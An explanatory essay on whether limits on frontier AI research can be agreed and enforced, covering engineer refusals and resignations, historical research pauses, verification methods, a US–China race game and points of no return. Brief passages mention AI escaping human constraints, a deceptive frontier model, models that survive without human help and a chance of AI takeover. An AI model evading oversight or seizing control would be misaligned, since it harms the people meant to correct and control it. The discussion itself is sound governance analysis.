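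Staged release needs good security as well as agreement. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days. Even without a leak, staging only delays release, so it helps if people use the extra time to find or build defences. Like an approval rule that covers only release, it does nothing to prevent damage during testing.

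### Refusing to work on weapons

In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean university, opened a research centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems. A newspaper reported that the centre would develop autonomous weapons. *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) reprints a letter that the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh organised in response. Its 56 signatories, who included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, refused to visit KAIST, receive its researchers or work with it until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". He gave that assurance within a day or so, and the signatories called off the boycott on 9 April, five days after announcing it.

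It is hard to tell whether the boycott stopped any work. According to Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off*, KAIST denied that it had ever intended to build such weapons. If that is true, the signatories obtained a public promise but did not change any project. The centre stayed open, and the published terms did not provide for inspections. The threat worked quickly because a university depends on foreign colleagues for visits and joint research. Hanwha depends on them much less, and KAIST's promise did not stop the company from doing the same work elsewhere.

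Google's staff had to pressure their employer over a military contract. In September 2017 the company signed a contract for Project Maven, under which its AI would analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Staff began protesting as soon as the contract became public in March 2018, according to The Intercept (2019). Firstpost reports that more than 4,600 employees signed a petition and at least 13 resigned. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

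The protesters changed what Google built, but the Pentagon still got its system. Google worked on Maven until the contract ran out in March 2019, and The Intercept (2018) reported that the company had not ruled out other military AI contracts. AI News (2019) reported that the data-analysis company Palantir then took over the project. Google's 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons lasted less than seven years, and in 2026 the company signed a new AI contract with the Pentagon. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan (2026) concluded that the staff now appeared to have limited leverage.

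In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Unitree and four other robot makers pledged not to arm their general-purpose mobile robots or help others do so. They also promised to review customers' plans where possible, but did not object to weapons that governments already used for defence. Ghost Robotics, an American company that did not sign, had already let a partner exhibit one of its four-legged robots with a rifle on its back. In May 2024, Chinese soldiers took a rifle-carrying robot dog to an exercise in Cambodia. Press reports identified it as a Unitree model, and Unitree said it did not sell to the military. Even if a maker keeps its promise, an army can buy its robots from a dealer and arm them itself. To prevent that, makers would need some control after the sale, such as software that disables a modified robot.

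In a 2026 dispute with Anthropic, the US defence department wanted to use the company's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which it considered today's models too unreliable to control. When Anthropic did not give way by a deadline in late February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the defence secretary declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California suspended the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel order.

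OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the deadline. It said the contract contained safeguards on surveillance and autonomous weapons, though it accepted the department's wording on lawful use. Anthropic had kept its rule despite serious consequences, but the department quickly found another supplier. On the day of the deadline, Max Tegmark wrote that basic safety should not depend on a company's internal policy and asked legislators to put the limits into law. The case also supports the opposite fear, that a government with power over AI companies may use that power to remove a safeguard.

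In each of these disputes, people refused a particular use, and the organisation they faced could look for someone else to do the work. This seriously weakens refusal as a way to keep armed robots out of the world, but it matters less to an engineer who mainly wants no part in building them. To prevent a danger such as loss of control, which one careless developer might be enough to cause, nearly everyone able to do the work would have to refuse.

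### Leaving the company

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention surged afterwards, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left, and he called the company's culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Out of control* links one such departure to industry insiders' demands for enforceable treaties and a worldwide licensing system for superintelligence.

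On 8 October Yoshua Bengio made leaving a general recommendation in an essay titled "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". The case for leaving is that a safety-minded engineer gives a company the skills and good reputation it needs, and her presence reassures the public. If she thinks the company is endangering everyone, she is helping it do that, even if she argues for safety in meetings.

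The usual objection to resigning is that it leaves fewer cautious people at the company. Suppose a team of ten has to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and three members have doubts. If those three resign, the other seven will release it unanimously, and the company may replace the three with people who have no doubts. People who leave also cannot see test results or report new dangers from inside. Evan Hubinger stayed at Anthropic and still said publicly that it had no plan for controlling superintelligence.

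Whether an engineer does more good by staying or leaving depends on what she does and what her employer lets her do. An engineer who makes training more efficient contributes directly to the danger, and staying gives her little say over releases. Someone who tests models for deception has a better reason to stay, as long as managers act on her findings. If they ignore the findings, she lends the company credibility without making its models safer. Having cautious engineers on staff did not prevent the Challenger launch, because managers overruled them.

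The effect of the 2026 resignations is still unclear. Anthropic later delayed its next model, but Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and he had already called for a slowdown. The Maven protest suggests that resignations have more influence when employees who stay also make threats. Google lost 13 employees over Maven, too few to stop a project, but thousands more had signed the petition.

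### Stopping only if others stop

An engineer who stops work alone may lose her job without slowing the AI race. The forum post *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a collective pledge instead. Researchers who signed would stop capabilities research for *K* months, but only once at least *N* employees at each frontier company had signed. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and agree to work only on safety.

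This conditional pledge removes the fear of acting alone. Suppose two researchers at rival companies would each stop if the other did, but neither will go first. Both can sign, because neither is committed unless the other signs too. Names would stay secret until the condition was met, and a website would show only how many people had signed at each unnamed company. Governments could learn something even from an incomplete count, because the signatories would be offering to give up their own pay or careers, whereas those who signed "Pacing the Frontier" did not have to give up anything.

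*N* is difficult to choose. If it were ten, the pledge might take effect easily but hardly slow a company with thousands of staff. If it were half of a company's key researchers, the stoppage would hurt, but the condition might never be met. The condition is even harder to meet because it requires *N* signatures at every company. The post lists seven companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. If each independently had a 70% chance of reaching *N*, the chance that all seven would reach it would be about 8%. Leaving out the two Chinese companies would raise that to 17%, but some American researchers might then refuse to sign for fear of helping China.

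Secrecy is another weak point. The website would have to check that signatories worked where they claimed, and according to the post, there is probably no risk-free way to verify a work email address. If their names leaked, signatories could lose their jobs. Foreign researchers in the United States on an H-1B work visa would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor, and researchers in China could draw their government's attention. No one could force signatories to keep their word once the condition was met. Publishing their names would put pressure on them, but each might still hope that the others would make the sacrifice.

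A reader of the post objected that progress might depend more on computing power than on researchers. The post's author thought a walkout would still slow the companies down but agreed that the opportunity might be closing. Anthropic already lets Claude lead some of its research, which supports that worry, because a strike by researchers would be much less effective if AI systems could carry on the work. The author could not organise the pledge and offered the idea to anyone who wanted to try it. The post also suggests first surveying researchers on whether they would sign any version, which would show whether the fear of acting alone is what keeps them at work.

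### Review boards and licensed engineers

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (2013) that AI research needs review boards like those that approve medical experiments. This proposal would replace voluntary restraint with enforceable duties. Experts would decide whether a project involved a system for a limited task or might lead to artificial general intelligence. Projects of the second kind could lose their funding or be partly or completely banned.

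American rules tell boards that protect human research subjects not to consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. In their ethics statements, some Stanford researchers discussed how to stop an assistive robot from hurting volunteers in the laboratory, which is a question for these boards. The board Yampolskiy proposes would ask whether the robot's learning method could also make a general-purpose model far more capable.

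Stanford's experience shows that researchers will tolerate an early review tied to funding. It does not show that a board would stop dangerous work, because the panel supported every proposal and its members were also trying to help colleagues improve their projects. A board that could end a project would meet more resistance. It would also have to distinguish limited systems from general ones, which is hard for a household robot that learns any chore from a video. Yampolskiy's boards would also need authority over companies. Otherwise, university researchers could take a forbidden project to a company, which already has more computing power.

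In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2024), Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, proposes regulating AI engineers like doctors. They would need a licence to build commercial AI products, the profession would set technical standards, and people harmed by substandard work could sue for malpractice. If an engineer refused dangerous work, the employer could not legally give it to somebody outside the profession, as it can under a voluntary code. Engineers would also have a personal reason to refuse, since doing the work could end their careers. The Volkswagen engineers who objected might have gone to the authorities if they had been under a duty to report and could have lost their careers for staying silent.

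Malpractice law suits some AI harms better than others. If a robot drops a patient because an engineer skipped a standard test, the patient can show who was careless and what harm resulted. If a frontier model turns out to be deceptive, a court would struggle to decide whose mistake was responsible, because thousands of people may have contributed to the model. As with company liability, nobody could pay for the damage from a catastrophe. Deterrence would have to come mainly from the threat of losing a licence, because a professional body can withdraw one before anybody is hurt.

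Courts would also judge engineers by the standard their profession set. Doctors can often defend themselves by showing that they followed accepted practice. If accepted practice among AI engineers is to train models that nobody knows how to control, an engineer who does so is not negligent by that standard. Licensing would then punish careless engineers but protect those who took the greatest risks by following accepted practice, unless the profession or the state first agreed what work no competent engineer should do.

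## Whether limits on research can be enforced

Even if everyone agreed on what AI engineers must not do, someone would still have to find out who was doing it. Scientists and governments have tried to limit dangerous research several times since 1939. Some of these limits lasted for years, but they seldom covered everyone who could do the work.

### Physicists who stopped publishing

In early 1939, soon after German chemists split the uranium atom, the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues in several countries not to publish measurements that would show whether a chain reaction was possible. Some agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its results that spring, and the others then saw no point in withholding theirs.

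A second attempt worked better. In June 1940 two physicists in California published their discovery of element 93, a step toward plutonium, and British scientists protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then persuaded the editors of American journals to send papers on fission to a committee, which could ask authors to wait. Authors could still get credit for being first, because the journals kept the submission date and printed the papers after the war. The government later took over and made secrecy compulsory.

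The limit on publishing fission research held until 1945, partly because there were few journals and the physicists shared an enemy. But it covered only publication, and American research on the bomb went ahead in secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, took this as a sign of secret work, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. An AI company that kept a cheap training method secret would likewise, at most, slow its competitors.

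### Pauses in biology

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked biologists worldwide to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. One kind would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants.

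Western laboratories generally kept to the pause. It lasted only seven months, few of them had mastered the technique, and they could expect to resume work once there were rules. Soviet scientists continued such experiments. Not everyone followed the later rules, either. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned a rat insulin gene with a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified.

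The US government used its funding to control gain-of-function research, which gives a germ new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. In October 2014 it stopped funding such work on influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. The pause affected 21 projects, though the NIH later exempted ten of them. In December 2017 the government ended the pause and set up case-by-case review. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause and told officials to replace the review policy.

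A funding pause is easy to enforce against a laboratory that depends on grants, but it does not cover work funded from other sources. In 2022 a team at Boston University combined parts of two strains of the Covid virus. The university said it had not needed to tell the NIH because it had paid for the experiments itself. Trump's order also asked for a plan to cover research without federal money. Likewise, a pause in research grants would affect almost no work on frontier AI models.

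### Edited babies and mirror bacteria

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. Chinese guidelines had forbidden this since 2003, and scientists at an international summit in 2015 had called it irresponsible. Several foreign scientists had known or suspected what he was planning, but none stopped him. A court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

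By the end of 2025, no team besides He's had announced the birth of a gene-edited child. The risk of prison probably helped to deter people, but so did weak demand, since couples can usually avoid passing on a genetic disease by testing embryos instead. Commercial interest is growing, however, and in 2025 the American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million for research on embryo editing. A ban on superintelligence would have to work much better than the rules He broke, because prohibitionists fear that a single violation could kill everyone, whereas a violation of the gene-editing rules affects one family and its descendants.

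The effort to prevent mirror life is the closest precedent for such a ban, because scientists want to stop before anyone knows how to create it. Many of the molecules in living cells can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but life uses only one of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, so it could spread through people, animals and plants. They asked researchers not to create one and funders not to pay for it. Some of them had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up that goal.

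Nobody has tested this restraint yet. The 38 scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, and no company earns money from one. Even so, biologists disagree about where to stop. Mirror-image proteins could make long-lasting drugs, but a method for producing them in quantity would also make a mirror cell easier to build. A regulator judging the household robot's learning method would face the same problem.

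Biology also shows how a treaty without inspections can fail. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 with no system for checking compliance. The Soviet Union had signed it, yet secretly employed tens of thousands of people to work on biological weapons. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the program had existed.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

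States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014 without agreeing on a binding limit. Campaigners hoped a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 would change this. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three organisations asked for one year of negotiations on a protocol that would ban some of these weapons and regulate others. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, also proposed negotiations.

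The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November without a commitment from states to negotiate a treaty. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), government experts now have two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that, in a UN committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations.

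The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision, as AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* explains. Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Some observers suggest negotiating outside the convention. Supporters of the bans on land mines and cluster bombs did this in 1997 and 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Several European countries near Russia have since left the land mine treaty because they want mines for their defence.

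Even a binding ban would be hard to verify. The same drone can wait for a pilot's order or choose its own target, depending on its software, and an army could change the software after an inspection.

| Limit | Who imposed it | What it covered | How long it held | Likely reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission results, 1940 | Journal editors and physicists, then the US government | Publication | Until 1945 | Few journals, a common enemy |
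| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Biologists | Some experiments | Seven months, then safety rules | Few laboratories, a short pause |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | US government | Federal funding | Three years, then case-by-case review | Laboratories needed grants |
| Edited babies | National laws and scientific norms | Pregnancies with edited embryos | Broken in 2018; no other team had announced a birth by the end of 2025 | Prison, weak demand |
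| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Biologists and some funders | Creating a mirror organism | Not yet tested | Nobody can make one, no market |
| Autonomous weapons | Nobody so far | No agreed limit | Talks since 2014 | Military value, consensus rule |

### What an AI inspector would have to find

Nuclear inspectors can look for uranium mines, reactors and enrichment plants, but AI research leaves fewer physical traces. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the algorithmic advances behind two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these advances with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of eight such chips.

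Proving that an idea works at scale takes far more computing power than trying it in a small experiment. Engineers report that many ideas succeed in small experiments and then fail in large models, and that some of the most important advances help large models much more than small ones. A secret group could therefore invent a method unnoticed, but it would then have to test the method on a large number of chips, which inspectors might detect, or risk relying on a method it had never tried at full size.

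The number of people to watch is also uncertain. Scher suggests tens of thousands of relevant researchers, but the figure could be a few thousand if it includes only technical staff at the leading companies, or tens of millions if it includes every software engineer. A government could keep a list of tens of thousands of people, though they would be much harder to persuade than the journal editors of 1940.

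Scher expects a ban to work partly by deterring people. If the research became a crime, investors would leave and most researchers would find other work. He guesses that research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the estimate speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the law will be enforced. If progress were proportional to effort, a year's progress would then take between ten years and a century. Progress might be faster than that, because the people who stayed could include the most determined and concentrate on the best ideas.

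### Four ways to check, and what each costs in privacy

Scher lists 28 mechanisms. Eight are for finding secret projects, twelve for watching organisations that have declared themselves, five for checking how known chips are used, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Five of the 28, such as public warnings from national leaders, do not verify anything in the usual sense.

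Scher considers whistleblowers one of the best ways to find a secret project. Governments would set up anonymous channels and pay for information. His model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Someone who exposed a secret government project might also need asylum for her family. Relying on whistleblowers intrudes little on privacy, because nobody collects data on people who have done nothing suspicious. But it works only if somebody is willing to talk, and the scientists who knew of He Jiankui's plans did not stop him.

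International inspectors could also search offices, homes and computers. Researchers usually keep records of their experiments, so a search might find good evidence. Foreign officials might also read an innocent researcher's private files, so Scher suggests requiring a warrant from an international judge whom her country had accepted. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets a member demand an inspection of any site in another member country at short notice, and that country cannot refuse. No member has used this power, which suggests that governments may hesitate to use a similar one for AI.

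Inspectors could review the code for every large training run on monitored chips and look for techniques that were unknown before the ban. A group that secretly invented a method on eight hidden chips could then not use it on the largest computers. The inspections would mostly expose companies' trade secrets rather than people's private lives, and software could read the code and report only suspected violations. They could not stop a government with its own large, secret data centre.

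The fourth mechanism, monitoring what people ask AI models to do, would intrude on far more people. Anyone running a model that can do AI research could use it to help break the ban, so software would have to scan users' requests and the model's answers. AI companies already scan for some forbidden uses, such as help with weapons. But under the ban, an international body would need proof that the scanning was complete, and the software would scan schoolteachers' conversations as well as engineers'. People could also disguise their requests, or run the model on chips that nobody monitors.

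Scher again warns that governments could misuse such powers. He thinks secret data centres are the hardest problem, and is unsure how easy it would be to verify a ban.

### The race as a game

Verification matters most between countries that do not trust each other. Trump objects that limits would let China win. Companies could raise the same objection about their competitors, but a government can impose a common rule on them, whereas no government has authority over both the United States and China.

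As an illustration, suppose the United States and China each choose between racing and holding back. If neither is ahead at the end, each gets 5 points. A country that gets ahead receives 8 and the other receives 2. If anyone races, both countries also lose 1 point for the added risk of a disaster that would hit them equally. The results are:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | US 5, China 5 | US 1, China 7 |
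| **United States races** | US 7, China 1 | US 4, China 4 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 7 by racing and 5 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 4 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for the United States either way, and the same is true for China. So both race and get 4 each, although each would have got 5 if both had held back.

A greater danger changes each country's best choice. If the shared loss is 4 points instead of 1, a country that races alone gets 4, which is worse than the 5 it would get if both held back. Each country then wants to hold back as long as the other does. This happens once the shared loss exceeds 3 points, the amount a country gains by getting ahead. Racing is still the better reply to a rival that races, because it yields 1 point instead of −2. As with cautious companies, good evidence that the rival has stopped would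 be enough to make a country stop too. Two governments with the same spies and chips could therefore behave quite differently depending on how dangerous they believe AI to be.

When the danger looks small, penalties can also keep countries from cheating. A country that cheats while the other holds back gains 2 points. If sanctions would take away 4 points, they deter cheating only when the chance of detection is above one half. Early detection also helps without sanctions, because the other country can start racing again before it falls far behind. The cheater then ends up with about 4 points instead of 7, which is less than it would have had by keeping the agreement.

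The table leaves out a lot. There are more than two countries, companies have their own interests, and a rushed race between two countries is probably more dangerous than one country racing alone. The table's numbers are also invented, and governments do not know the real ones.

### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

American officials mostly talk as if the first version of the game were the right one. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" or "SI" to mean all AI, not only AI far beyond human ability. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) quotes Trump repeating on 20 November that "whoever wins SI wins". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States must stay ahead because its own frontier laboratories are the best defence against cyberattacks that use Chinese models.

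Trump also opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He called the technology "almost completely good", but said people had to watch it. After meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said they both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as the rules did not destroy trillions of dollars of value.

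At a summit in September, the US and China set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. Bessent expected the two governments also to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests could prevent misunderstandings, and if they convinced both governments that the danger was large, each would have more reason to hold back.

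After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a more general account from China's news agency Xinhua, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

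The Chinese government's view of the danger is harder to determine. On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay by 青原 (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). 青原 wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

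jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that it does not call for slowing down. Most of it concerns other problems, such as the gap between rich and poor countries. 青原 blames "individual countries" for repeated export controls that have damaged trust, and says this makes it hard to cooperate on military AI or joint risk assessment. The essay recommends starting with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief and public health. It also defends each country's right to choose its own form of regulation, which would be difficult to combine with foreign inspectors reading code in Chinese laboratories.

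Neither government offered in these statements to hold back if the other did. The United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips in the same week as the summit. An American official can defend this as a way to stay ahead, and a treaty supporter might also welcome it, since chips that stay in known data centres are easier to count. But a Chinese official has reason to see it as a sign that the United States is racing.

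The two countries could still change their minds. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. He doubts that leaders would accept anything similar for AI today, but thinks they might if they came to see it as the only way to avoid a catastrophe. Missiles are much easier to count than small groups of chips, though, so an AI treaty would need either more intrusive inspections or more tolerance of doubt about compliance.

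### The closing window

Barnett, who also works at MIRI, argues that governments should prepare now because they may soon lose the ability to restrain AI at all. He lists 15 ways this could happen and considers five of them almost impossible to reverse. Two of the five are better training methods and entirely new approaches to AI, which are hard to undo because nobody can make people forget an idea. The other three are the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of a model that can survive without human help. A government's refusal to allow inspections is easier to reverse, because it can accept them later.

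Limits on AI research would be harder to enforce once a developer had trained a dangerous model, even if the developer never released it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The developer could promise to delete the model, but other governments could not confirm that every copy was gone. Training normally produces many copies on different machines, and the files of the largest freely available models fit on an ordinary hard drive. Because any copy could be run on a few chips, inspectors would have to watch small groups of chips everywhere.

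Automated research would weaken enforcement in another way. The threat of prison or disgrace may not deter a program as it deters people. If AI systems could do the research, a secret project would need few employees, so it would have few potential whistleblowers. Somebody could also copy a capable AI researcher onto new machines, whereas human experts take years to train. Scher sees one advantage for enforcement, because close surveillance of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of people. His estimate that a ban would leave 1% to 10% of the effort seems to assume that most of the work still depends on people who can be deterred. It would be far too optimistic if a few lawbreakers each had thousands of AI researchers.

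Barnett also cites estimates that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ operations to train today. Sixteen H100s, the largest group that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, can do about 5 × 10²³ operations in a year, or one two-thousandth of what the model needs. They could train it within a year after about seven years of progress at the slowest rate in Barnett's range, or after less than two years at the fastest.

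Opponents of limits, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, can use the same figures to argue that if a rule will fail within a few years no matter how many inspectors a government hires, it may only hold back the people who obey it. Barnett cannot say when it will be too late, because nobody knows where the points of no return are. A critic can reply that governments may already have passed one.

Much then depends on whether governments can slow research in addition to counting chips. If a ban cut the pace of progress to a tenth, the seven years in the example would become about 70, and the two years nearly 20. If it failed to slow research, the limit on chips would soon be useless, so the futility argument is strong against a permanent ban that regulates only computing power. It is weaker against a delay, because a limit that works for five years gives safety researchers that time even if somebody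 gets around it in the sixth. A delay could still do harm if a secret project overtook the companies that stopped.

Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation who formerly led safety work at the US government's AI testing centre, thinks developers should probably slow down now, until security and governance are good enough for them to stop later if they have to (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He believes an AI takeover would be about as likely as not if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

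Barnett's own recommendations are milder and would not stop any research yet. He wants governments to locate AI chips, require new chips to report their location, and make developers disclose dangerous abilities. He also wants small buyers to rent computing power from cloud companies instead of owning chips. If limits on AI are futile, these measures would waste some money and effort. They would also burden people nobody suspects of anything. A university robotics laboratory that now trains its robots on its own machines might have to rent a company's machines instead, and the company or the state could then see more of its work and cut off its access.
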